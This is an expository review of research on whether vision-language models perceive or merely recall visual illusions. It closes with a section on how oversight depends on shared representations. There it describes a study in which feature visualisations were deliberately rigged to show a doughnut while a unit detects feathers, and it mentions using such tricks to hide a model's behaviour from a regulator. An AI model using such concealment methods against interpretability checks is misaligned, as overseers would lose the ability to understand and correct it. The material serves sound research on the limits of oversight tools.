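When Ullman added "In the following visual illusion" to the question, the three leading models treated all or nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions, and did much worse on the controls too. This is weaker evidence of recall, because the added words were false and could themselves lead a model to report an illusion. But even without those words, the leading models described some of the plain controls as illusions.

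The scoring can't show whether the models saw the real illusions as people do, because Ullman gave a model credit either for reporting what people see or for identifying the figure as an illusion. The test also used only one look-alike per illusion, so it doesn't show how large a difference has to be before a model notices it.

### The design of VI-Probe

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems with VI-Probe, a set of 27 illusions: 11 of size or length, 7 of brightness or colour, and 9 of orientation. One is the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which the same circle looks smaller among large circles than among small ones.

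The researchers altered each original at ten strengths to make *inverted* images, in which the correct answer is the opposite. For example, equal circles become unequal, or straight lines become curved. The researchers also made a control version of each original and inverted image by removing the inducers, such as the surrounding circles.

Every image came with two opposite questions, such as "Are the two circles the same size?" and "Are they different sizes?", and a model had to answer both correctly to get credit. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores zero. Without this rule, it would have done very well on the originals, because "yes" was the correct answer to the standard question for 25 of the 27 illusions.

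The paired questions also distinguish contradictory answers from consistent errors. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, contradicted itself by giving the same answer to both questions in 47% of pairs. GPT-5 did so in only about 8% of pairs, but its answers to another 31% were consistent and wrong.

An average over originals and inverted images hides how a model reaches its score. A model that always judges the targets equal gets about 100% on the originals and 0% on the inverted images, for an average of 50%. Eleven of the fifteen models averaged between 46% and 49% on the illusions, but their separate scores differed enormously:

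| Model | Original illusion | Inverted illusion | Original control | Inverted control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

### The illusion multiplier

The last column gives the *illusion multiplier*, which compares the change in accuracy on the illusions with the change on their controls:

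R = |A(original illusion) − A(inverted illusion)| / |A(original control) − A(inverted control)|

A is the accuracy on each kind of image. Sun and colleagues also add 0.001 to the denominator so that it is never zero. For GPT-5, accuracy fell by 91.72 − 4.45 = 87.27 points on the illusions and by 96.55 − 52.24 = 44.31 points on the controls, so R is 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97.

Sun and colleagues interpret an R well above 1 as a sign that memory overrides vision. They take a value near 1 to mean that memory and perception compete, and a value below 1 to mean that the model's vision is weak.

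It is plausible that GPT-5 recalls the textbook answer. Adding the inducers lowered its accuracy by only 5 points when the targets kept their original properties, but by 48 points when the correct answer was inverted. Recall would produce this pattern because the textbook answer is right for the original images and wrong for the inverted ones. But the pattern could also arise if the inducers make the targets harder to compare and GPT-5 answers "same" when the comparison is hard, since that would lower accuracy mainly on the inverted images. GPT-5 also failed on nearly half of the inverted controls, which have no inducers to identify a famous figure.

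Recall may also affect the controls. Ullman's results suggest that even a plain pair of shapes can trigger a model's recall of an illusion, which would lower accuracy on the inverted controls and make R too small. Another control with unfamiliar but equally distracting surroundings would help to separate errors caused by recall from those caused by poor vision.

A smaller test gives better evidence of recall. Sun and colleagues removed the two orange central circles from the Ebbinghaus figure, left the surrounding ones, and still asked whether the orange circles were the same size. GPT-5 answered as if they were the same size every time, while none of the Claude or Qwen models did. GPT-5 also called the Müller-Lyer lines equal when only the arrowheads remained, but that answer is less clearly wrong because arrowheads are made of lines.

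R is much less informative about the other models. For Claude Opus 4.1, the inducers lowered accuracy by 21 points on the originals and 22 on the inverted images. Sun and colleagues see competition between memory and perception, but the inducers may have made both kinds of image equally hard. If recall were important, it should have protected the model's accuracy on the originals.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a low R mainly because it got only 22% of the original illusions right, so its accuracy could not fall much further. By Sun and colleagues' own figures, it lost 8 points on illusions and 64 on controls, although they describe the two losses as nearly identical.

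The formula also uses absolute values, so R doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. On size illusions, the older GPT-4o-mini scored 20% on originals and 67% on inverted images, the opposite of the pattern expected from recall. Its control accuracy fell from 94% to 53%. Its R is 1.15, much as it would be for a model that relied on memory. Sun and colleagues do recognise that this model's pattern is reversed.

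### Why do larger changes seem harder to see?

As the strength of the change increased, accuracy on the inverted controls fell from about 70% to 25% for GPT-5 and from about 70% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.1, even though a large difference between two plain lines should be easier to see than a small one.

Sun and colleagues define strength as the level at which they invert the factor that controls the illusion, such as relative size, and say that larger values are stronger. They don't explain why greater strength makes the controls harder. They attribute the models' failures on illusions to recall, but recall of a famous figure can't easily explain a similar decline after the inducers are removed. In one passage they describe the visual signal in the inverted controls as degraded, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that people can readily see the change.

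A higher strength might leave a smaller physical difference. The *VI Probe* dataset gives each image both a "base scale" and a "strength", so strength may not be the size of the difference. If the scale is reversed, the comparison with people would need rethinking, because Sun and colleagues mark the strength at which people reliably detect the change and argue that most models fail on the illusions before reaching it.

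The description of GPT-5's results is also inconsistent. Its accuracy reportedly stays between 0% and 5% on the inverted illusions and falls from 70% to 25% on the controls, yet Sun and colleagues say the gap stays constant at about 62 points. With these figures, the gap should shrink to 25 points or less.

The uncertainty affects R too, because accuracy on the inverted illusions is averaged over the ten strengths. A different mix of strengths could change R even if the model stayed the same. The large gap between GPT-5's accuracy on original and inverted illusions doesn't depend on the scale, but the finer rankings of models by R do.

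### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Sun and colleagues also told the models to set aside prior knowledge and judge only from the image. On size illusions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on inverted images from 2% to 66% but lowered its accuracy on the originals from 98% to 14%. They conclude that the instruction switched the model from recall to visual analysis, and that GPT-5 can see the differences when it isn't relying on memory.

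The instruction clearly changed which answer GPT-5 favoured, but there is no sign that it made the model better at telling equal targets from unequal ones. The average of its two scores fell from 50% to 40%, while a model that always answered "same" would get 50%. The gain alone would support the conclusion that GPT-5 had started comparing the circles, but the loss doesn't fit, because a model that compared them should also have noticed when they were equal.

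The inducers still affected GPT-5's answers, because it got every original control right after the same instruction. The wording may have suggested that the familiar answer to a famous figure was wrong. Alternatively, the inducers may distort GPT-5's estimate of size, as they distort a person's, and recall may normally hide the distortion. The test can't distinguish these explanations because GPT-5 was never asked which target looked larger.

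When Sun and colleagues added visual hints (alignment marks or grids) to the size illusions, 13 of the 15 models did better on the originals, and the same 13 did worse on the inverted images. A grid should make unequal lengths easier to notice, so these models probably didn't use it to compare the targets.

### Newer models and the DataCV challenge

The models in VI-Probe date from 2025 or earlier. A competition at the DataCV Workshop (2026) used VI-Probe's images to test whether newer models could do better with help. Entrants could not train or fine-tune a model, so they had to use prompts, image processing and tools. The classic-illusion track had 630 test images, and the score was the average of a model's accuracy on original images and its accuracy on inverted ones.

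*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored 90.48% with Claude Opus 4.6, getting 98.57% of the originals and 82.38% of the inverted images right. The system first altered each picture to make the comparison easier. For some size illusions, it isolated the two shapes, mirrored one and laid it over the other, so that any difference in size appeared as a ring around the edge. The model then answered five times, and the system used the majority answer.

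This shows that a model can answer correctly when someone lays out the comparison for it, but it doesn't show that the newer model can do so unaided. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 got only about 63% right on a small sample. The system also relied on its designers' knowledge of the test. For one kind of length illusion, the prompt named the illusion and told the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference was dramatic.

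The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain. Zha and colleagues say the small sample had 63 images, and the full system's score of 98.41% matches 62 correct out of 63. But no number of correct answers out of 63 gives the 62.75% reported for direct questioning. That score and those of the other simple methods are all possible with 51 images.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Shortcuts*, left the images unchanged and used only a prompt, which told the model to avoid numerical estimates, separate the targets from the background, and consider the opposite answer before deciding. They scored 69.05%, with similar accuracy on the original and inverted images. In the ranking they give, the winner scored only 71.67%, and another team got 83% of the originals right but 35% of the inverted images.

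Guo et al. and Zha et al. both report coming second, but their scores differ by more than 20 points, so they can't be describing the same ranking. The DataCV Workshop lists a silver medal beside Guo et al.'s paper.

*Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (Wang and Wang, 2026) used models from Google's Gemini Flash family, mainly Gemini 3 Flash. Without tools, accuracy was nearly perfect on the original illusions and well below chance on the modified images. Wang and Wang suspect that the training data are unbalanced, because almost all illusion-like pictures online are real illusions rather than altered versions with the opposite answer. They couldn't test this by changing the training data because the competition's rules didn't allow it.

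They then gave the model tools to draw lines, crop the image and place parts side by side. In the Hering illusion, straight lines look bowed against a pattern of radiating lines. When a modified version contained a line that really was curved, the model usually drew a straight reference line in the right place. But it still often called the curved line straight, even though the two lines visibly diverged in the image it had made.

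Wang and Wang think prior belief overrode the visual evidence, but they don't report how often this happened. The model could also have placed the reference line using only the target's position, so it may never have detected the curve. Asking it where the two lines were furthest apart, without asking whether either was straight, would help show whether it had detected the difference but not used it in its answer.

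## Illusion answers that survive being told the truth

VI-Probe and the competition based on it asked models about physical facts, such as whether two lines are equal in length. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines can answer that question correctly and still see one line as longer. Vision scientists regard illusions as evidence about perception, not just belief, largely because they persist in this way. To look for similar persistence in a vision-language model, researchers also have to ask it how the picture looks.

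Watanabe (2026) asked two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, both kinds of question in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*. Watanabe had earlier led the PredNet study of the rotating snakes.

### New drawings and eight levels of instruction

The study used 25 classic illusions of size and shape, brightness, colour, illusory contours, motion and depth. A program drew each one in three versions. The normal version shows the illusion. The reversed version rearranges the inducers. In the reversed Müller-Lyer figure, for example, the other line looks longer. The control version removes or disables the inducers. Watanabe made four drawings of each version, with different colours, sizes and positions, giving 300 images in all.

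For 13 of the illusions, the model had to choose between two sides or answer "same". The other 12 had yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains a triangle. For these 12, the reversed version was another form of the illusion with the same expected answer.

Watanabe asked about every image at eight levels of instruction. For the Müller-Lyer figure, they were:

1. A false fact, that the line people see as shorter is slightly longer, followed by "Even so, which line looks longer?"
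2. No information, only "Which line looks longer?"
3. A warning not to be fooled by appearances
4. A question about the physical fact, "Which line is actually longer?"
5. A statement that the figure is an illusion
6. The kind of illusion
7. The name of the illusion
8. The truth, that the lines are equal, followed by "Even so, which line looks longer?"

Only the fourth level asks what is there. The other seven ask how the picture looks.

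Each level had three wordings, and Watanabe asked each one 16 times per image, requiring a one-word answer. This gave 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers per model in each of two settings, thinking off and thinking on, or 460,800 in all. Thinking lets a model reason before it answers. With thinking on, Haiku used it in 99% of cases and Sonnet in 31%.

### Two measures that allow for habits

The plain share of illusion answers can mislead. The words "Even so" invite an answer other than "same", and a model may simply tend to answer "top". For the two-sided illusions, Watanabe therefore ignored the "same" answers and calculated

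D = illusion-side answers / (illusion-side answers + other-side answers)

Suppose a model picks the illusion side 60 times, the other side 15 times and "same" 25 times. Then D = 60/75 = 0.8. A model that always answers "top" picks the illusion side on the normal images and the other side on the reversed ones, so its D is 0.5.

For the yes-or-no illusions, the measure is the *stimulus effect*:

Δ = share of illusion answers on illusion images − share on control images

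If 94% of both the illusion images and the control images get the illusion answer, Δ is 0. If the illusion images stay at 94% but only 20% of the control images get that answer, Δ is 0.74. Watanabe counted an illusion as driven by the stimulus if the 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 0.5 for D, or above 0 for Δ.

### Fact and appearance

| Model | Illusion answers, question of fact | Illusion answers, truth stated | D, truth stated | Illusions driven by the stimulus, truth stated |
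|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

The models almost never gave illusion answers when asked about the physical fact. They did give them when asked about appearance, even when told the truth, told that the figure was an illusion, or told which illusion it was. Among the appearance questions, only the warning "don't be fooled" reduced illusion answers, perhaps because a model can interpret it as a request for the physical fact.

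The share of illusion answers isn't enough by itself. Haiku without thinking gave the illusion answer 71% of the time after being told the truth, but its D of 0.55 means that the inducers hardly affected which side it chose.

Sonnet's scores also varied widely around its average of 0.85. With thinking on, its D was 1.00 for the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures. It was 0.46 for the Ponzo figure, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer, and 0.50 for the Jastrow figure, in which the lower of two identical arcs looks larger. Scores on the yes-or-no illusions varied even more, with Δ ranging from −0.28 to 1.00 and averaging 0.33.

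When given the false fact, Sonnet mostly agreed with whichever side the statement named on control images, but it mostly chose the illusion side on illusion images, even though the statement contradicted it. Something about the illusion images evidently influenced its answers more than the statement did.

### Illusion answers without an illusion

For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer to the control images as well. They reported a spiral in the Fraser figure even after Watanabe had removed the twist that makes its circles look like one. They reported movement in control versions of two motion illusions, the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna–Brelstaff rings. For these three figures, the models gave the illusion answer 94% to 100% of the time in every setting. The fourth figure was the Kanizsa triangle, which is similar to the Kanizsa square but has three notched disks. In the control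 version the notches face outwards, but the models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time, and Sonnet did so more often than on the real illusion.

These results resemble Ullman's finding that older models reported illusions in look-alike images that contained none. However, a Δ of 0 doesn't prove that the inducers had no effect, because if the control image already gets the illusion answer every time, the rate can't rise. The Kanizsa control is also ambiguous. Its three disks still mark the corners of a triangle, so a person limited to "yes" or "no" might say yes too. Watanabe had no human participants, so nobody knows whether people would. Watanabe also took the expected direction of every illusion from earlier literature, and some of the new drawings may affect people differently.

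The fifth figure was the rotating snakes. The answers from all four settings described the control rings, which look still to people, as turning. Haiku's choice of direction was unrelated to the order of the patches. But in 99% of its side answers to the neutral question, Sonnet with thinking named the direction people would be expected to see.

### Seeing the illusion or knowing about it

Like the earlier models, these models may represent the line with arrow tails as longer in their representation of the picture, or they may only have learned that people say it looks longer.

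Watanabe gives three reasons to think that more than memory is involved: the drawings were new, the models' answers changed when the inducers moved, and the models answered the question of fact correctly. But learned knowledge would produce the same results. Someone who knew the rule "arrow tails make a line look longer" could apply it to a drawing in any colours, and would have to change the answer when the tails moved to the other line. A model could also learn to answer the question of fact from captions, which typically explain both that the lines are equal and that one looks longer.

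An illusion answer that persists after the truth is given is weaker evidence in a model than in a person. A person who still says one line looks longer is reporting an experience that knowledge has failed to change. If a model has learned the illusion's caption, there is no reason for "this one looks longer" to disappear when it is told "the lines are equal", because the two statements don't conflict.

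The rotating snakes suggest that knowledge explains at least some of the answers. People seem to need a change in the light reaching the eye to see the rings turn, but the models received one still picture. Sonnet probably didn't see motion as a person does. It could have inferred the direction from the order of the patches, and its D for the neutral question rose from 0.61 to 0.99 when it was allowed to think. Yet this counts as a stimulus-driven illusion by Watanabe's criterion. A high D shows that an answer depends on the inducers, but it doesn't show how the inducers lead to the answer.

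In a check before the main run, the illusion's name and typical answer also appeared in the summaries of the models' thinking before the models answered. This is fairly direct evidence of recall, but written reasoning can't fully explain the result, because Sonnet's D was still 0.81 after it was told the truth with thinking off. Watanabe concludes that the data can't separate the two readings. One-word answers make this harder because they don't show whether a line looks slightly or much longer to the model. Both models also come from one developer, so they may have learned about illusions from much the same material.

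### Real differences beside the inducers

Watanabe checked that the models could detect real differences. For 11 illusions, half of the control drawings contained a 10% difference, such as one line being longer than the other. With thinking turned off, Haiku chose the larger side in 77% of cases. In each of the other three settings, the model chose it in at least 99%.

These drawings had no inducers, however. VI-Probe found its failure in figures with both inducers and a real difference, where GPT-5 usually still gave the textbook answer. Watanabe's study has no such images, so its near-perfect results on questions of fact don't rule out that failure. The correct answer for all its two-sided illusion images was "same", so a model that answered "same" to any famous figure would have got them all right. Sun and colleagues had the opposite gap, since they asked only about facts and tested older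 models.

In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked separate questions about what a figure is actually like and how it appears. They used 14 kinds of genuine illusion and matching "fake" ones, in which the target that people would expect to look larger really was larger. Fifty-two people helped check the images. For every fake illusion, the most common human answer to each question was correct.

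GPT-4o got both questions right for 75% of the genuine illusions, compared with 62.5% for people, who often misjudged the physical fact. But it got both right for only 14% of the fake versions of the illusions it had answered correctly. For another 81%, it correctly said that one target appeared larger but got the physical fact wrong, typically by calling the targets equal. Claude 3.5 made this kind of mistake on 94%.

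GPT-4o is the better example of recall, because its score on the same fake illusions rose from 14% to 52% when the researchers removed the inducers. Claude 3.5 still got only 12% of these control images right, so it may have had trouble seeing the differences, or a habit of answering "same". Both models are old. Shinozaki and colleagues also didn't include real differences that oppose the illusion. When the real and apparent differences point the same way, the appearance question can't show whether a model sees an illusion, because the target that should look larger actually is larger.

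### Looking for the illusion inside the network

Answers alone may never settle the matter, but researchers can also check whether a network's activations contain the distortion. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this with a decoder. The decoder is like the one used on the monkeys' neurons, but it learns to read a property such as line length from a network's activations, using scrambled figures that cause no illusion. If the network distorts length as people do, the decoder should then overestimate the line with arrow tails in the intact figure.

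A 2026 version of the study tested 15 vision networks. Most showed no Müller-Lyer illusion, and the results for the Ebbinghaus figure were mixed. Most overestimated the lower arc of the Jastrow figure, some by a factor of ten. Sonnet's answers were almost the reverse, with a perfect D for Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus and none of the human bias for Jastrow. If Claude's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into activations for the language model, resembles these networks, Claude's Müller-Lyer answers probably don't come from the encoder. Only Anthropic could check whether the encoder resembles them.

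A network can also carry a trace of an illusion that never affects its output. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) compared activations for pairs of identical patches in 35 colour illusions. The activations differed more in six models trained to remove noise than in networks trained to classify. Inserting the activations from an illusion into the processing of a matching control image didn't measurably change the resulting picture. But different activations don't necessarily mean that the network misrepresents a patch's colour, because they also reflect the patch's surroundings. A decoder trained on colour would test this more directly.

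Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of a full vision-language model in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, using a figure the model was unlikely to recognize. The figure has a short slanted line at the lower left and 11 dots down the right edge. If extended, the line would hit the top dot, but 131 people judged that it would hit dot 4.65 from the top, on average. Five models also answered too low. In a separate check, four models failed to name the figure in any of 80 attempts.

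The researchers could examine the activations of one of the five models, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B. A linear decoder, or *probe*, located the correct dot from the image encoder's activations with an average error of 0.71 dots. The model's answers were off by 4.22 dots when it counted from the top and 5.60 from the bottom. The researchers also converted the activations at each layer of the language model into probabilities for the next word. The most probable word was "1", the right answer, in the middle layers, but "5" in the late ones. The researchers suggest that the late layers impose a bias learned from the way people describe what they see.

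A simpler explanation is that the model was guessing. The correct dot is at the end of the column, so any error is in the same direction as people's errors. Someone who always chose the middle dot would score 5 on the study's illusion index, which runs from 0 to 10, and three of the five models scored between 4.9 and 5.2. Qwen's answers averaged 5.2 starting from the top and 5.4 starting from the bottom, as if it tended to answer "five" either way. People's averages were 4.7 and 6.4, which is consistent with choosing a dot somewhat above the middle. Watanabe and colleagues recommend putting the correct dot in the middle of the column in future figures, which would test whether the models were guessing.

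Qwen's responses changed only when the prompt included a hint or the answer. Instructions to ignore prior knowledge had no effect, and neither did 390 introductions, including ones that told the model it was a sniper or an octopus. When the researchers stated the correct answer, the average fell from 5.45 to 1.35. In the instruction-ladder study, the illusion answers persisted even after the truth was stated, but the question there was how the figure looked, whereas Qwen had to name the dot the line would hit.

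*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides better internal evidence for the kind of failure VI-Probe found, although it comes from ordinary pictures. The study used pairs such as a normal ostrich and one edited to have three legs. A small Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures and gave the same, now wrong, number for 131 of the edited versions. In about half the cases where it gave the familiar number, a probe at some middle layer assigned the true number a probability above 50%.

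A probe may be able to read the true number even if the model doesn't use it. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran the model on the normal picture and replaced its activations at the last word of the question, one layer at a time, with those from the edited picture. Replacing them in the middle layers hardly changed which number the model favoured. Replacing them at layer 27 of 36 or later moved the model noticeably towards the edited picture's number. The visual information was therefore present well before it had much influence on the answer. Sun and colleagues saw a hint of the same pattern in VI-Probe, where a large Qwen model's representations clearly separated images by the strength of the change, even though its answers mostly didn't reflect the change.

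### An experiment that could separate the two readings

The most useful images would keep the inducers and vary the real difference in small steps in both directions. Suppose people see the two Müller-Lyer lines as equal when the one with arrow tails is 8% shorter. Researchers could draw that line at lengths from 20% shorter to 20% longer than the other and ask people and models both which line looks longer and which is longer.

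A model with a human-like distortion should change its answer about appearance at around 8%, and closer to 0% when the tails are shorter and the illusion is weaker. A model that only applies a rule about arrow tails should keep choosing the same line well past 8%, or switch at a point that doesn't depend on the tails. The question of fact would show whether the model still reports the real difference when the figure is famous. Watanabe's published drawing program already lets users vary the length and angle of the tails, so most of the work would be testing people.

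A model might have learned the usual size of a famous illusion as well as its direction, so the experiment would also need figures that nobody had described before the model was trained, and human answers collected after training. Even then, the model could predict some of the results from a general rule, such as "dark surroundings make a patch look lighter".

For open models, researchers could also switch off the stored knowledge. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked either what colour it was or what colour strawberries usually are. They found that answers about the usual colour depended on a small set of *attention heads*, the parts of a network that move information between positions in its input. Removing these heads, between 2.5% and 4.8% of the total, changed 68% to 96% of those answers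 to the colour in the picture, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers about the visible colour.

If removing such heads also eliminated a model's illusion answers without harming its ability to compare plain lines, those answers would almost certainly depend on learned knowledge. If the answers survived, the result would be harder to interpret, because different heads may supply the colour of a strawberry and facts about illusions. Decoding line length from the model's layers could then help. If the decoded length was already too long in the image encoder, that would point to a perceptual distortion. If it stayed accurate until the late layers, and the error appeared only when the question was about appearance, learned descriptions would be the likelier source.

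## Where oversight depends on shared representations

To oversee an AI system, people, or tools they trust, check what the system does and why. Many of these checks work only if the system groups its inputs roughly as people do. People rely on this similarity when they interpret a picture of what part of a network detects, rate examples for a system to learn from, or let a program check images for them. If the groupings differ, the check can fail without anyone noticing.

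### Pictures of what a unit detects

A *unit* is one output of a layer, or a group of outputs produced by the same filter at different places in an image. *Feature visualisation* is a way to find out what a unit responds to. Like metamer synthesis, it starts from noise, but it changes the image to maximise one unit's activation instead of matching every activation at a stage. If the result looks like feathers, a researcher may label the unit a feather detector.

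Researchers have added regularisers to make these pictures easier to interpret. As with metamers, a regulariser can make an image look natural without making the network more human-like. Suppose a unit responds as strongly to a speckled pattern as to feathers. A regulariser that penalises speckle steers the search towards feathers, so the label "feather detector" will look right and people won't expect the unit to respond to speckle.

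*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that feature visualisation can produce a picture unrelated to a unit's behaviour on photographs. The researchers modified Inception-V1, an image classifier with one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts. They trained a small classifier to distinguish natural images from synthetic ones, which it did with 99.49% accuracy. They then added a unit that copies the feather unit when the image is natural and the doughnut unit when it is synthetic. The new unit detects feathers in photographs, but feature visualisation produces a doughnut. A variant produced the Mona Lisa. Scrambling the visualisations for the whole last layer in this way reduced accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

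They also did this without the extra classifier. Feature visualisation drives units to much higher activations than photographs do, so they added filters to a ResNet50 that have no effect until an activation exceeds the natural range. Visualising any of the 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

A company could use such a trick to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator, although Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether that is realistic. They were more interested in whether ordinary networks also process these pictures differently from photographs. In an unmodified Inception-V1, they compared the activations for each class's visualisation with those for photographs of that class. Two photographs of the same class score 1 on their scale, and two of different classes, such as a cat and a pizza, score 0. The visualisations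 scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network.

Odd colours and textures could explain the low scores in the earliest layers, but they are a less convincing explanation for those in later layers, which other researchers have described as responding to parts of objects. The check covered one network and one visualisation method. Metamers would probably score low on it too, because their activations usually differ from the natural image's before the matched stage. This matters less for metamers, because they are meant to show only which inputs produce the same activations at a stage, not how the network processes a photograph.

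Better visualisations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because feature visualisation can at best find the images that activate a unit most and least. Suppose one unit computes 0.9a + 0.1b from two pixels, a and b, and another computes 0.1a + 0.9b, where white is 1 and black is 0. Both units are most active when both pixels are white and least active when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. But when a is white and b is black, the first unit outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1.

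Geirhos and colleagues proved a similar result for neural networks in general. Let f_max and f_min be a unit's highest and lowest activations. Someone who always predicts the midpoint is wrong by at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2

and no rule for interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller error for every network. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show that people's predictions are usually bad. The researchers recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always looking at natural images that activate the unit as well.

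A wrong label can do more harm once people act on it. *Towards Integrated Alignment* describes *steering vectors*, which push a running model's activations towards or away from a chosen concept. If the label doesn't match what the activations represent, steering will change something other than what the overseer intended.

### Labels and ratings from people

People label a picture according to what they see in it, but a network learns from its own representation of the picture. If someone labels a photograph of a lizard "animal", the classifier that grouped lizards with plants and fruits in the study by Muttenthaler and colleagues might extend the label to plants and fruits but not to dogs. More careful labelling wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the original label was correct.

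The same can happen when people rate a system's actions. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a robot that is penalized for stealing candy. The robot should infer that it shouldn't steal other things, without having to try each one. In the simplest version of the paper's method, with one rated action, the robot predicts the score of a new action by multiplying the old rating by the similarity of the two actions. If stealing candy scores −3 and the robot represents stealing a toy as 0.9 similar, it predicts −2.7 for stealing the toy. If the similarity is only 0.1, it predicts −0.3 and may try stealing the toy.

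With many rated actions, the prediction becomes

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y is the list of ratings, K holds the similarities among the rated actions, and K* holds those between rated and new actions. Under simplifying assumptions, Wynn and colleagues derived that errors in K* do more damage than equal errors in K, and their experiments agreed.

People rated 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and judged how similar the actions were. Similarities also came from 16 models that turn text into lists of numbers and from several GPT models. A simple learning program used one model's similarities at a time. It made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, learning from the human ratings as it went, and was then tested on the other 25 without further learning.

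The more closely a model's similarities matched people's, the higher the program's average rating and the fewer immoral actions it chose, both during learning and on new actions. Average ratings followed a similar pattern for ten kinds of judgement, including honesty and fairness. The exception was an action's difficulty, where the link wasn't significant for new actions. Human-like similarities weren't the best choice when the program had to learn the number of characters in each description, so their advantage doesn't extend to every task.

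Models with more human-like similarities may also have been better language models in other ways, which could explain some of the correlation. In a separate simulation, Wynn and colleagues deliberately corrupted the similarities, and performance fell. With enough corruption, the program did worse with the similarities than without them. But the uncorrupted similarities came directly from the moral scores, so they were bound to help. The human ratings also covered only actions related to justice, and all came from English-speaking internet users in the United States. The researchers call representational alignment helpful but not sufficient for learning human values.

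A system can also misread what people want when it learns from their behaviour. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery's courtyard only by walking through a building, and she goes to the restaurant because she doesn't know the building is unlocked. A system that assumes she knows about this route will conclude that she prefers fast food.

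The standard method looks for the preferences R that best explain a person's path ζ, assuming the person knows the true layout. Rane and colleagues also inferred the layout as the person understands it, T̃:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

They tested both methods on simulated people in simple mazes. In the case like Alice's, the standard method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, and the joint method inferred the right one. Of 100 human participants, 70% got this case right, compared with 98% or 99% for the three easier ones.

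They also derived a limit on how much worse a system can do by ignoring the person's understanding:

gap ≤ γ · R_max · D / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest possible reward, D measures how far the true layout differs from the one the person has in mind, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. Small misunderstandings can therefore cause large losses when a system plans far ahead, though an upper limit doesn't show that they usually do.

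The maze results suggest that a system doesn't have to represent the world as people do, as long as it models how they represent it. However, the researchers told the system exactly how a person's understanding might differ from the truth. Giving a system that information is much harder when nobody has described how a network's categories differ from people's.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, claim more broadly that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can even try to align values. *Alignment Games* (2026) notes that conceptual alignment is hard to observe directly, and that researchers disagree about whether AI systems have anything like concepts. It proposes letting people inspect and correct the interpretation that guides a system's behaviour in the current task, without treating that interpretation as a faithful description of what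 happens inside the system. This may be enough for working together on a task, but not for an overseer who needs such a description.

### Photographs that an image encoder merges

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. A program can use CLIP to check whether a picture fits a description, and many vision-language models use its image encoder. If the encoder gives two visibly different pictures nearly the same numbers, any checker that depends on it may miss the difference.

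*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for such pictures in two large image collections. The researchers looked for pairs that CLIP encodes alike but that DINOv2, a network trained on images without text, encodes differently. They measured likeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A *CLIP-blind pair* scores above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. One pair differs in whether a dog faces left or right.

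The researchers wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs of photographs and gave a model credit only if it answered both questions about a pair correctly. Guessing would give 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which would be about 92% of pairs if their errors were independent. GPT-4V trailed people by more than 50 points, and every other model except Gemini scored below 25%. A model that can't tell the two photographs apart will tend to give the same answer to both questions and get one wrong, which could explain the scores below chance.

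On a related set of 135 pairs, ten CLIP-style encoders scored between 19% and 39%. The researchers sorted the pairs into nine groups, such as direction, counting and viewpoint, and concluded that larger encoders solved only two of them. But each group has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes a group's score by 6.67 percentage points, and *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting the groups individually. The low overall scores are firmer evidence than the results for any one group.

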